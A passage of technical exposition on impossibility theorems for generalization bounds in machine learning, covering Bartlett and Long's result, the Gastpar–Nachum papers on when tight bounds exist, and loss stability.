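Bartlett and Long's impossibility theorem concerns guarantees of good performance, so their own objection doesn't apply to it. It covers bounds computed only from the learned model, n and the confidence level δ, however they are proved. To be covered, a bound must also hold for every distribution whose features and labels have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian of fixed scale, and it must never grow by more than a constant factor when the number of examples increases by up to a factor of two. Bounds that shrink as n grows always meet this last condition.

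The distributions on which such a bound fails have Gaussian inputs and continuous noise. On these distributions, the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk is of order 1/√n, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time. This happens for most sample sizes n, and the proportion of such n increases as δ decreases.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned models. Take n = 1000 as an illustration:

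1. In the bad situation, nature first picks 1,000 inputs at random from a high-dimensional Gaussian. Training and test examples then come only from this list, each with a fresh noisy label. In 1,000 draws, about 632 of the inputs appear at least once, and about 368 appear exactly once.
2. The interpolator reproduces the noisy label of each input it saw once. When such an input comes up again with new noise, the expected squared error is 2σ², twice the minimum. These inputs make up 37% of the distribution, so the excess risk is at least about 0.37σ², and a valid bound must be at least as large.
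3. If an input appears several times, only the average of its labels affects the minimum-norm solution. We can therefore merge the repeats, which leaves about 632 distinct inputs with one label each, and the learned model is the same.
4. In the good situation, nature draws about 632 inputs directly from the Gaussian and gives each a label with the same noise as the merged ones. No input ever recurs, and the interpolator's excess risk is small.

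The learned model has the same distribution in both situations, so a bound computed from it can differ between them only because the sample sizes, 1,000 and 632, differ. The growth condition limits the effect of that difference to a constant factor. Since the bound must be large in the bad situation to hold there, it must also be large in the good one. To make the argument exact, Bartlett and Long randomise the sample size so that the numbers of times different inputs appear are independent.

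This theorem applies to stability bounds that depend on the data only through the norm of the learned parameters. It does not apply to the benign overfitting theorem, which uses the true eigenvalues of Σ, or to the leave-one-out error, which uses the training set itself. The true eigenvalues are hard to estimate from a sample because, in benign cases, all but a few eigenvalues of the sample covariance are within a constant factor of each other. Repeated inputs, however, can be detected directly in the training set.

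### Bounds that may also use the training set

Letting a bound depend on the training set is not enough to make it tight in general. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies classification without label noise, where some function in the model class labels every input correctly. It shows that if the class has VC dimension d and n is at most d/2, then for any ε below about 1/8, no formula applied to the learned model and the training set can come within ε of the population error for every algorithm and every such distribution. Any such formula fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the paper considers.

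A valid bound has to be loose somewhere. To see why, suppose that the inputs are uniform over 4n points, that every labelling of them is possible, and that the bound always holds.

1. Consider the algorithm that picks, among all labellings that fit the training data, the one with the smallest value of the bound.
2. The training set covers about 22% of the points. On the others the algorithm can only guess, so its error is about 0.39 for nearly every true labelling.
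3. The bound for the labelling it picks must therefore be at least 0.39. The true labelling also fits the data, so its bound is at least as large.
4. Another algorithm might output the true labelling, perhaps because it always outputs that labelling whatever the data. Its error is 0, but its bound is still at least 0.39.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that this category includes bounds based on VC dimension, weight norms and the flatness of the training loss, though they acknowledge that others classify some of these differently. They describe the earlier theorems as limits on uniform convergence alone, which is accurate for Nagarajan and Kolter's result, but Bartlett and Long's is broader. Gastpar and colleagues' own result covers any model class with a large enough VC dimension, while both earlier theorems concern particular linear problems in which the distribution changes with n.

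This first result does not cover stability bounds, because they depend on the algorithm. For algorithm-dependent bounds, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between the algorithm's accuracy and the bound's tightness. One of their examples uses parity functions, which label an input by whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable subset of these functions, no bound for it can be within 1/4 of its true error on every parity distribution.

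### Algorithms with no tight bound

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies a kind of preference between models that rules out tight bounds. Let F be a set of functions with values ±1. An algorithm is F-interpolating if it returns a member of F that fits the training data whenever one exists. F is nearly orthogonal if any two of its functions agree on about half of all inputs. The paper proves that if F has roughly 2ⁿ nearly orthogonal functions, then for some collection of noise-free distributions, any estimate of an F-interpolating algorithm's true error computed from the training set is off by about 1/4 or more, with probability at least 0.16.

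The number 1/4 comes from a tie that the data cannot break. Suppose that one function in F is the true one. Each wrong function fits all n training labels with probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so on average about one wrong function survives. If exactly one does, the algorithm returns either the true function, with error 0, or the wrong one, with error of about ½. The training set is the same in both cases, so any single estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. If the functions' labels behave like independent coin flips, exactly one wrong function survives in 37% of training sets, and an estimate then fails half the time. Adding the cases with more survivors gives a failure probability of about 0.26, above the 0.16 that the theorem guarantees. (The 2023 paper found the corresponding limit of 0.45 for a problem with 11 classes, where a wrong function has an error of 10/11, and half of that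 is 0.45.)

The algorithm is unstable in this situation, because one more example may eliminate the wrong function and change the error from ½ to 0.

It isn't clear how far this applies to neural networks. For it to apply to a network trained on 50,000 images, the network would have to favour a set of about 2^50,000 nearly orthogonal functions. A second theorem in the paper applies to any class of large VC dimension d and gives an error of 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, but it requires n to be at most √d/10. Even if the MNIST network had a VC dimension of 26 million, the upper limit given in the first section, the theorem would cover at most about 510 training images, and the network had 55,000. Gastpar and colleagues list the range between √d and d as an open problem. Both theorems also require the bound to work across a collection of distributions, and real images may occupy a much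 narrower range. The 2023 paper recommends proving bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

### Loss stability

The 2025 paper also proves that an algorithm that is stable enough over a collection of distributions has a tight bound on that collection. Stability here means remove-multiple loss stability, which concerns how much the model's population risk changes when several training examples are removed at once.

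Holding out some data shows why this suffices. A model trained on all but 1,000 of the examples can be tested on those 1,000, which estimates its population error with a standard error of at most 0.016. If removing the 1,000 examples changes the population error by at most 0.01, the same estimate is within about 0.04 of the error of the model trained on all the examples in 95% of cases.

Uniform stability is a much stronger requirement than loss stability, because it takes the worst case over test points and datasets. Loss stability compares two averages over the whole distribution, for the datasets that do occur, so a large change at a few inputs has little effect. For the nearest-neighbour rule with clean labels and one threshold at ½, uniform stability is 1 for every n, but removing 100 of 1,000 examples raises the expected error only from 0.0005 to 0.00056. In the regression with ten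 strong and a million weak directions, the same removal raises the expected population risk from 1.011σ² to about 1.012σ². The σ² floor does not affect loss stability, which never uses the loss on an example that the model has fitted.

Weaker notions of stability give weaker guarantees for a single training set. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) divides the literature into bounds from uniform stability, whose failure probability falls exponentially, and bounds from weaker notions such as hypothesis stability, where it falls only polynomially. Hypothesis stability averages the change in loss over test points. It implies the still weaker error stability, which, like loss stability, compares only overall errors. If all we know is that the population error changes by 0.001 on average, Markov's inequality allows a change of up to 0.1 in 1% of cases.

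A tight bound obtained by holding out data also explains little about why an algorithm generalises. Gastpar and colleagues excluded validation sets from consideration in 2023 for this reason, calling them a measurement after the fact. To predict good performance in advance, one would have to show from the algorithm and the distribution that the loss is stable and the error is small. Stability alone does not guarantee a small error.

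Loss stability is also not necessary for a tight bound. If the collection contains only one distribution, one can compute the population risk of any learned model exactly, even if removing a single example would change that risk enormously. The 2025 paper therefore also gives a characterisation in terms of the variance of the learned model's population risk across the distributions in the collection that remain possible given the training set. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$*, summarise the result by stating that an algorithm generalises tightly if and only if this conditional variance is small.

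Gastpar and colleagues nevertheless ended their 2025 conference slides by asking whether any single quantity is both sufficient and necessary for a tight bound. The variance condition is close to a restatement of the definition, because the estimate of the risk with the lowest expected squared error is its average given the training set, and that error equals the expected conditional variance. In the tie between two functions, the risk is 0 or ½ with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4, the value in the theorem. Computing the variance in practice would require knowing which distributions could have produced the data.
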